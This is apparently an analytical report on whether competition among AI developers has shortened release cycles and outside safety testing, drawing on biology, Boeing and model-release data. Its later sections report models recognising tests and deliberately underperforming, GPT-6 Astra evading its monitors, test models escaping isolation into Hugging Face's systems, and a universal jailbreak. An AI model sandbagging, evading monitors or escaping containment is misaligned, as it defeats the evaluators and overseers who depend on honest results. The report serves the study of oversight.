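Evidence from real work is better than evidence from games, but few fields have an objective measure of quality. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is an exception. Researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Being first also matters a lot to a scientist's career. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the archive to study how competition affects quality.

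They first estimated how much attention each structure was likely to attract, using only what scientists knew before they began working on it. Then they compared structures at the 90th percentile of estimated attention with those at the 10th. Teams were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to race each other for the more promising structures. Researchers finished these structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

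Promising proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups published about 20 per cent of their structures in journals, against more than 80 per cent for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about being first. They spent longer on promising structures. Compared with these groups, other scientists finished promising structures over four months faster, and the quality was 0.4 standard deviations lower. Hill and Stein consider this a cautious estimate, because the public groups probably felt some competition too.

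Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and others read that probably nobody was. Those told to expect a competitor said they would finish sooner and do fewer quality checks. The scientists reported only what they would do, but Hill and Stein assigned the two versions at random, so existing differences between the two groups can't easily explain the result.

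AI developers could cut their testing to gain a lead that is worth only a little, if they believe it is worth more. Scientists have similarly hurried to publish first, even though losing that race did them limited harm. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that the losing teams were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all, although the winners received more attention.

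This is the strongest evidence here that competition can make skilled people check their work less. It also shows that the damage can be temporary. Later teams redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. But a badly tested AI model may have millions of users before anyone improves it, whereas a poor protein structure sits harmlessly in an archive. The model's users also have no public score for how careful its developers were.

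### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

Boeing's rushed work on the 737 MAX killed people. Boeing developed the plane, an update of the 737 from 1967, in response to the A320neo, a new airliner from its main competitor, Airbus. Lock-in is much stronger for airliners than for AI assistants, because airlines keep their aircraft for many years and train pilots to fly them. Lion Air alone ordered 201 of the MAX planes in 2011, more than five years before American regulators certified the first one.

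Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), the main congressional inquiry, describes how a faulty sensor on each plane set off new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software read only one of the plane's two sensors of that type, so a single fault was enough to set it off.

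The committee named competition as one of several causes. The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes* quotes the committee's finding that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo. According to ASIS International's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX*, the pressure led the company to cut costs and avoid anything that would slow production. In WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, Rick Larsen, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, says managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms.

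The inquiry can't establish how much of the failure was due to competition. Democratic staff wrote the report, which also attributes the failure to wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, Boeing's lack of openness and weak supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Airbus competed in the same market without a comparable disaster. Still, the case shows how a rival's successful product can put pressure on safety work, even where a regulator must approve each design.

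Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules, so an AI developer's review could also fail without leaving out a required step. The planes kept flying after the first crash, until a second killed 157 people less than five months later. Fixing an AI product after release likewise protects people only if the fix arrives before the next failure.

Boeing also had strong reasons to be careful. A crash is visible, investigators can usually trace its cause, and much of the cost falls on the manufacturer. In terms of the one-week calculation, Boeing's *f* was high. An AI developer's *f* is probably lower, because it may be hard to prove that a fraud or cyberattack depended on one company's model.

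## Have hit products shortened rivals' release cycles?

Successful launches have led rival AI companies to declare emergencies and move staff between projects, and one launch probably led a rival to release a model up to three weeks early. A lasting effect on release cycles is much harder to find. OpenAI and Anthropic release models far more often than they did in 2024, but they have other reasons to do so, and some of the increase is due to their selling more kinds of model.

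### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of search, and the company declared an internal "code red", setting other work aside. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch.

Of the three best-known cases, Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest example of a company reacting to a hit product. Most people in the field then considered Google the leader in AI research, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design that ChatGPT's model used. But Google had no popular chatbot.

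*Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Pichai on what Google would have done without ChatGPT. He said that "in a different world" it would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that the product still had many problems at the time. He may have meant a few months after ChatGPT's launch, in which case Google released Bard about when it would have anyway, or a few months after Bard's actual launch, in which case ChatGPT brought the release forward by that much. The first reading seems more natural, since he was explaining how OpenAI had got there first, but he was also looking back after almost three years.

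On either reading, ChatGPT could not have shortened Google's release cycle for chatbots, because Google had not released one before.

### US developers after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates the release of its reasoning model R1 to 20 January 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to ClickUp's *DeepSeek Updates and Changelog*. R1 roughly matched the reasoning model that OpenAI was already selling, so American developers faced a hit product rather than a stronger model. It didn't sell a platform, though, because the app was free and DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so any company could host it. Investors were more worried by how little R1 seemed to have cost to train, and Nvidia lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value in a day.

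Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive and wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but that schedule predated R1. The company had announced the model in December and planned to release it around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote that o3-mini was finished and would ship in about two weeks.

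OpenAI may have brought other releases forward, as Altman promised, but their original dates aren't public. Anthropic and Google also released major models by the end of March. Such models take months to prepare, so both companies had probably started work on them before R1 appeared.

### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 (Google, 2026). On 1 December, Altman declared a code red in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He delayed advertising plans and other projects so that more people could work on improving ChatGPT. According to press accounts of the memo, the delayed projects included AI agents for shopping and health and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo.

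The trigger this time was mainly a stronger model, Gemini 3, which had done well on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. Google had put it into many of its products the day it was released. Gemini was also gaining users, but it had already reached 650 million monthly users in October, before the new model came out.

GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come out 97 days after GPT-5. 9to5Mac relayed a report by The Verge that OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.2 on 9 December, sooner than expected. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* says the company had originally planned the release for later that month.

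OpenAI disputed that account. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". The company had been building the model for many months, and some business customers had been testing it for several weeks. Executives also said OpenAI was developing several releases at once, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

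Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.2 in the ten days after the memo, but it could have brought forward the launch of a nearly finished model. If the original date was no later than 31 December, the release came at most 20 days early. The original schedule would then have put GPT-5.2 at most 49 days after GPT-5.1, half the previous gap. In that case, OpenAI had planned most of the shortening before it moved the date, though the reports don't make clear whether it had done so before Gemini 3 appeared.

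The next main model, GPT-5.4, came out on 5 March 2026, 84 days after GPT-5.2. Bringing one launch forward shortened the gap before it and may have lengthened the gap after it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*, quotes Lightcap describing the code red as "a way of forcing company focus" that would end. The code red also slowed some products, since staff had to leave other work to move to ChatGPT.

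### How fast the industry releases models

Three cases can't show what usually happens, so it is worth looking at all releases together. The best-known figures are average pooled release gaps, in days, for whole groups of developers:

| Count | Developers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | 7 | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (to mid-July) |
| Keenable | 10 | 17 | 7 | 4 | 4 (to end of July) |
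| 新智元 | 2 | 73 | – | – | 18 (to September) |

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, uses a broader definition and counts 84 releases in 2025, compared with Segreto's 24. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) relays figures for only OpenAI and Anthropic.

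The total number of releases depends heavily on what counts as one. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper, lists 29 frontier releases by five developers between 2024 and April 2026, or about one a month. Tunguz (2026) counts about 20 a month from the major labs since November 2025.

The pooled gap between releases also shrinks when more companies join. If five developers each release a model every 90 days, with releases evenly spaced, a new model appears every 18 days. That gap falls to 9 days if five more developers join on the same schedule or if the original five halve their cycles to 45 days, so the pooled gap alone is not enough to tell which happened.

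Segreto attributes much of the fall in the pooled gap to new entrants, but new entrants can't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI each shortened the gap between their own releases. By Segreto's figures, Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, a drop of 75 per cent. OpenAI's fell from 103 days to 52 and then 35, a drop of 66 per cent. The pooled gap fell by 72 per cent over the same period.

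Release rates changed differently at other developers. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) compared five companies up to June 2026, excluding minor updates. Anthropic had roughly tripled its rate to six releases a year, and OpenAI had more than doubled its rate to five. Google's rate was flat until it rose in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's was steady at about two a year, and Meta had released no frontier model for more than a year.

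If a rival's success generally made developers release sooner, more of them should have sped up. Meta had at least as much reason as OpenAI to worry about competitors, yet it stopped releasing models for a time after a disappointing one in April 2025. A company that has fallen far behind may need to rebuild before it can release faster. Meta was releasing models again by September 2026, when it brought out Muse Spark 1.3.

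### Checking the counts

Developers' own announcements support some of these figures and complicate others. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list six model launches from 5 February to 30 June 2026, an average of 29 days apart, the same as Segreto's figure. But that average excludes the 73 days between the last model of 2025 and the first of 2026. Including that gap raises the average to 36 days.

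OpenAI's four main releases from GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February to GPT-5.6 on 9 July were 51 days apart on average. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also list GPT-5.3 Instant, which came out two days before GPT-5.4. Counting it as a separate release lowers the average to 39 days, close to Segreto's 35.

Segreto's count stops on 16 July. From then until the end of November, six of the same seven developers released at least 18 more models:

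- Anthropic launched six, ending with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, which count as one.
- OpenAI launched models on four dates, two of which appear in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026): GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and GPT-6.2 on 17 November.
- Google launched at least five, including Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and Gemini 4 Neon, which Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list as available in one of its tools by 23 November.
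- DeepSeek, Meta and xAI launched at least one each. DeepSeek also revised its existing models four times.

That is one release every 7.6 days, not counting any from the seventh developer, Moonshot. The pooled gap between releases was therefore no longer than in the first half of the year. It may not have been much shorter, but the missing releases make that hard to tell.

The same announcements reveal another problem with these averages. A developer that sells several kinds of model can release more often without updating any of them faster, just as an industry can when companies join it. Anthropic sells Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, in rising order of capability. These are the gaps between successive versions from May 2025 to November 2026:

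| Anthropic's models | Days between successive versions |
|---|---|
| Fable | 84, 69 |
| Opus | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Sonnet | 130, 141, 133, 90 |
| Haiku | 357 |

From February to November 2026, Anthropic launched a model every 25 days on average, but it never updated any single model line that quickly. Opus came closest to a steady pace, with a new version about every 60 days. Opus and Sonnet updates have both become more frequent, but by much less than the company's overall average suggests.

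Google's record depends even more on which models are counted. Its Flash models, which are faster and cheaper, came out 153, 63, 23 and 20 days apart between December 2025 and September 2026. Among its top models, Gemini 3.1 Pro came out 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 4 Argon took another 236 days. This may be why SwiftAlerts reports that Google sped up in the spring of 2026, while Segreto reports that Google's average gap between releases grew that year.

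### Other reasons for frequent releases

Developers can make several releases from one base model, which they produce in the long and expensive first stage of training. A shorter later stage, called post-training, improves how the model reasons or carries out tasks. DeepSeek says it "only re-post-trained" the version of V4-Flash it released in July 2026, which has the same design and size as the April preview. OpenAI's o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 but took longer to produce each answer, and OpenAI referred readers to o3's system card for the full safety details.

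OpenAI doesn't usually say which models share a base, but a model's knowledge cut-off date gives a clue. Willison (2025) notes in *GPT-5.2* that the cut-off was 30 September 2024 for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2. So GPT-5.1 was probably an update of GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 probably had a newer base or much more training. That supports OpenAI's claim that it had been working on GPT-5.2 long before the code red.

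Companies have also started to give version numbers to smaller improvements. Segreto points out that developers used to save improvements for an annual flagship and now release them as they go, a change they can make only once. OpenAI began to name its models by generation and size with GPT-5.6, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. Sol was then the flagship, Terra the mid-range model and Luna the cheap one. OpenAI can now update each size separately, and every update adds to a count of releases.

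But models have improved faster, so the change isn't only in how they are named. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed progress speeding up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast as other models. Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is because each small gain shows up sooner, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis with scores filled in for every day between releases, and the main result held. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. When a new training method produces useful gains every few weeks, a company has something new to sell that often, regardless of what its rivals do.

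AI may now also be speeding up its own development. According to Anthropic figures reported by 新智元, Claude could lead less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development work on its own in February 2026, but 26 per cent by August. At OpenAI in mid-August, AI agents were putting in 3.1 times as many working days as the human researchers. This fits SwiftAlerts' finding that the companies with the most popular coding tools sped up while others didn't. But AI-led research can't explain the whole change, because Anthropic's average gap between releases had already halved in 2025, before Claude could do much of this work unaided, though ordinary help with coding may have contributed then.

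A shorter release cycle doesn't by itself mean a shorter testing window, because more computing power lets a company develop several models in parallel. Suppose each model takes six months from start to finish. A company that works on one at a time releases a model every six months. With enough computing power to run three projects at once, starting a new one every two months, it releases a model every two months and still spends six months on each.

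Competition may lie behind some of these explanations. A company might buy more computing power or release smaller updates because it fears losing customers. In September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days. Altman told CNBC that week that everyone was speeding up, but he attributed the recent burst partly to people returning from their summer holidays. None of these companies could have built a model in response to another's release that week. At most, they could have changed the launch date of one that was nearly ready.

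### What a sound test would need

The effect of a hit product is the difference between when its rivals released their next models and when they would have released them without the hit. Nobody can observe the second date, so a researcher would need to estimate it from developers that the hit affected less. The researcher would measure how much each developer's release cycle changed after the hit, then check whether it shortened more at the developers with the most customers to lose. A change that affects all developers, such as a better training method, would largely cancel out in this comparison.

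The Gemini 3 episode allows a rough comparison between rivals with different exposure to a competitor's product. OpenAI was highly exposed because Google was competing for ChatGPT's consumer users. Anthropic was probably less exposed, since most of its revenue comes from businesses.

| Average days between main models | Before Gemini 3 | After Gemini 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra) | 97 | 62 | −36% |
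| Anthropic (Opus 4 to Opus 5.5) | 93 | 60 | −35% |

OpenAI's release cycle shortened by about a third, and Anthropic's by almost the same proportion. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that OpenAI's greater exposure to Gemini 3 made it speed up more.

This is only an illustration. OpenAI's "before" figure is a single gap, and Anthropic's is an average of two, the second of which ended six days after Gemini 3 came out. The OpenAI figures exclude coding models and cheaper versions, and in October it held back a flagship that would have shortened its average. Anthropic also competes with Google for programmers, so Gemini 3 may have led both companies to release sooner. A better test would include several hits and define a main release in advance, because choosing the definition afterwards can produce almost any result.

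Even then, a small effect would be hard to detect. The seven gaps between Opus models have a standard deviation of about 21 days. With the same variation and six gaps on each side of a hit, a change of less than about 25 days could easily be chance. In the best-documented case, OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward by 20 days at most, so a test of this size would probably miss an effect that large. Waiting for more releases would make it easier to rule out chance, but it would also leave more time for other causes to change the cycle.

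Researchers have made little progress on this question. Fernández Domingos and Han describe direct evidence on AI races as limited, which is partly why they ran an experiment with volunteers. *Racing to Release* (2026) comes closer to real releases. It applies Hill and Stein's approach from structural biology to developers who adapt the same open-weight models and compete for attention on Hugging Face. Those developers mostly modify other people's models, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about a company that trains its own. For frontier developers, the most useful evidence would be internal schedules from before and after a rival's launch, which would show how many days each planned release had moved.

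## Has faster release meant less safety review?

Outside testers usually get between a few days and three weeks with a frontier model before its release. The EU's code of practice describes four working weeks as appropriate for most evaluations, and nearly every published testing window is shorter than that. Windows were already this short by September 2024 and have not steadily shrunk since, although OpenAI and Anthropic now release models far more often. Testers complain of haste, but they rarely connect it with a rival's successful product.

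### How long outside testers have had

Many developers have used outside testers without publishing how long the testers had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures and quotes their sources. miclchen gathered the figures with an AI model's help and some spot checks. The last column of the table below converts them roughly into working days.

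| Model | Released | Outside testers | Published window | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | Recruitment began 7 months before release | Not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Various groups | "A number of weeks" | Not stated |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About 10 weeks before release | 50 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
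| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (OpenAI's system card gives 15 days) | 11–15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
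| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

The UK institute is the British government's AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

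After GPT-4o, no evaluation in the table lasted 20 working days, though GPT-5's came closest. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 working days before release, but its evaluation took three weeks, and it delivered preliminary results on 1 August, six days before launch. Evaluators can therefore have less time to test a model than the period between first access and launch suggests.

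These figures stop in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model gives no dates for outside testing. OpenAI had announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra. That was 18 full working days before the launch, but the announcement date doesn't show when outside testers got access to the model. Without such dates, nobody can tell whether testing windows changed in the autumn, when several companies launched models within days of one another.

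### Short windows, but no steady decline

The best-known evidence that safety review has declined is a Financial Times report from April 2025. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

That contrast probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release, but the published record doesn't show how long any of them had access. Testers tried several versions of GPT-4o during the ten weeks before launch and continued for about six weeks afterwards. These periods cover whole testing campaigns, whereas METR's six days with o1-preview were one organisation's time with one model. Testing time may well have fallen, but the published figures can't show by how much.

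Following a single evaluator gives a fairer comparison. METR had 6 to 12 days with the o1 models in 2024 and 7 days with GPT-4.5, then about three weeks with o3 and GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's average gap between releases fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025, by Segreto's count. METR's time with each model mostly increased, the opposite of what we would expect if faster releases had limited its work.

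The UK institute, by contrast, received Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch and tested Opus 4.5 for eight days, but had only three working days for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, which had come out 111 days after its own predecessor. This fits the idea that a shorter release cycle leaves less time for testing. But CAISI had a week with both Opus models, so the change may have been specific to the UK institute.

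Undisclosed review periods could change either finding. Developers have more reason to publish a long review period than a short one, so the undisclosed periods may be shorter than those in the table.

Faster releases can also strain evaluators even if the time for each review stays the same. Twenty working days are 28 calendar days. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic released a model every 29 days on average and OpenAI every 35. A team that spent 28 days on each of Anthropic's models would have had almost no break between them and no time for OpenAI's.

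Apollo Research is a company that tests whether models deceive people or secretly work against their developers. Its *Scheming research* lists seven system cards that Apollo contributed to in the year to 7 August 2025, and nine in the following 11 months. Six of those nine were for OpenAI models, including every main model from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, so OpenAI did not stop using Apollo when it sped up its releases. The list shows that Apollo tested these models, but not how thoroughly.

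### What testers say about the pressure

One tester quoted in the Financial Times report called the shorter testing "reckless". Some researchers inside OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first and relied on automated tools and tests of near-final models. A year later, SecureBio was testing GPT-5.5 for biological risks, so OpenAI had not abandoned outside checks for them.

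By July 2026, the complaint had spread beyond one company. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they are getting far less time, in some cases days instead of weeks. Evaluators often have to share one connection to the model, with capped usage. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described cost as another obstacle. A client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company dismissed the concern and told him its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

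Evaluators have an interest in asking for more access, because testing models is their business, but they also have reasons to keep quiet. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side".

Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. It received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February without a formal assessment from Apollo. Apollo had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Its decision is stronger evidence than a complaint, because Apollo gave up the chance to publish a result.

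OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and Apollo did assess that model. Apollo may have received it earlier or needed fewer new experiments for it. Apollo may also have had too few people to assess both models properly. If so, the competing launches would have harmed the review of one model even if neither company had cut its own testing. The published record doesn't show which explanation is right.

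Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Sonnet 4.5 that the outside testing was arranged at "fairly short notice", with a "very rapid turnaround".

The UK institute's work on GPT-5.5 shows a different weakness. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly check the final version. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account of whether the fix worked.

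### What a short window leaves out

The institute needed only hours to find a serious fault, so a short window can still be useful. But it may leave no time to check the repair. If an evaluator has eight days, finds a fault on the sixth and gets a repaired version three days later, the window has closed before the evaluator can test it.

Rare behaviour also takes time to find. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 2,000, a tester has to run about 6,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. That takes six days for one tester with an allowance of 1,000 tasks a day, but 24 days for each of four testers who share that allowance equally. An eight-day window would be long enough in the first case and far too short in the second, although both would appear as eight days in a system card.

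Evaluators with too little time can raise false alarms as well as miss dangers. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with more time are less likely to overstate what a model can do. A developer that wants to avoid needless safeguards therefore has its own reason to give evaluators more time.

The same number of days of testing may also achieve less than it used to. Models increasingly recognise tests and sometimes behave differently in them. Apollo found strong evidence of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also deliberately underperformed on some tests. In May 2026, it found an even higher rate of test recognition in Meta's Muse Spark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, when testers pushed it to evade them. Evaluators now have to find out both what a model can do and whether its test results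 reflect its normal behaviour. Even if METR had been given three weeks with a model in 2026, as it was in 2025, its review could have become less reliable.

### Why days are a poor measure of safety review

Outside access is only one part of a review, and developers have several ways to make a short one go further.

The most important change to safety review is automation. OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses two kinds of test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and every model the framework covers goes through them. "Deep dives", such as laboratory studies or work by outside experts, follow if the company's Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. OpenAI said it needed tests that suited a faster pace of release. That statement is the clearest written evidence that faster releases changed how a developer reviews its models. It doesn't show that review got worse, because automated tests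 can cover far more cases than people can. But they mostly find the problems their designers thought of, and a model near a danger threshold may not get the deep dive it needs if its automated score looks low enough.

Developers also carry evidence over from one model to the next. OpenAI expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond those it has already tested. On 22 September 2026, it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card as an appendix, and a week later it added a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. If a new product uses a model OpenAI has already tested, a second full review would repeat a lot of work.

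Safety review can miss growing risks when a developer releases many small updates instead of one large one. OpenAI's framework covers an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Suppose ten updates each make a model 3 per cent better at some dangerous task. None looks significant, but together they make it 34 per cent better. A developer can avoid this problem by comparing each update with the last fully tested version rather than the previous update.

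More staff can also make up for fewer days. Microsoft had more than 70 experts testing GPT-5 over several weeks. Seventy people working for two weeks put in 700 working days, more than five people do in six months. But Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its experts' hours are not equivalent to those of independent testers.

Some testing no longer depends on a release date. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, a period about as long as the EU's 20 working days, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside four companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In November, OpenAI went further and began letting METR, Apollo and two other organisations assess its systems from a secure workplace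 on its premises, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors who are already on site when a model nears completion don't have to start from scratch a week before launch.

This work arguably matters more than the last few days before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, long before customers get it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A longer window before public release would not have prevented that. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. OpenAI could therefore be spending much more on safety while outside testers still get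 only eight days.

The time given to outside testers still matters. Automation, reused evidence and internal monitoring are mostly the developer's own work, and a company in a hurry may judge its own results generously. An independent tester can challenge that judgement only with enough time to produce evidence.

### Rules that take rivals into account

OpenAI's safety framework contains a provision that links its safeguards directly to what competitors do. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company says it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it

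- rigorously confirms that this has happened,
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT may only send the attacker to the rival. But this argument holds only if the two models are about equally useful to attackers. A second model may also be cheaper or easier to use, or succeed where the first one fails.

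Critics saw the provision as an invitation to cut corners. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the provision showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. The provision's conditions make the critics' reading too strong, but they still leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. If safeguards were scored out of 100, and OpenAI scored 90 and its rival 40, OpenAI could fall to 41 and still keep its promise to be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

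The provision applies when a rival's system is dangerous and poorly protected, however few people use it, so a popular assistant with good safeguards gives OpenAI no grounds to weaken its own. The provision covers the level of safeguards, not the length of testing. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum number of days for outside evaluators, so the company can shorten their testing time without invoking the provision or telling anyone.

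Under a less-noticed passage in the same framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that already exists because of other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. A rival's release could therefore influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI using the formal exception. OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight the group gives to this factor.

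Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had similar provisions. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures described there might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both companies have since revised these documents, so the provisions may no longer apply.

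OpenAI is not known to have used its exception. It had an obvious opportunity with Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* justifies the release by saying that these protections reduced the risk enough, and does not claim that a rival had already made the danger unavoidable.

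OpenAI's safety rules have fallen behind its models. In April 2025, the company expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting it. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level, and the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework makes no exception for rivals' releases in the part on how much risk the company will accept.

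A company can also publish less safety review by deciding that a model doesn't need a safety report. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying that it was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI's updated framework because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given some extra training).

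### How much rivals' products explain

The Financial Times report comes closest to linking shorter testing to competition. According to City AM's summary, OpenAI cut its testing time while racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says AI companies are "all in a rush". This is evidence of a general race, but it doesn't identify a product that OpenAI was responding to or show how much time the company would otherwise have allowed for testing.

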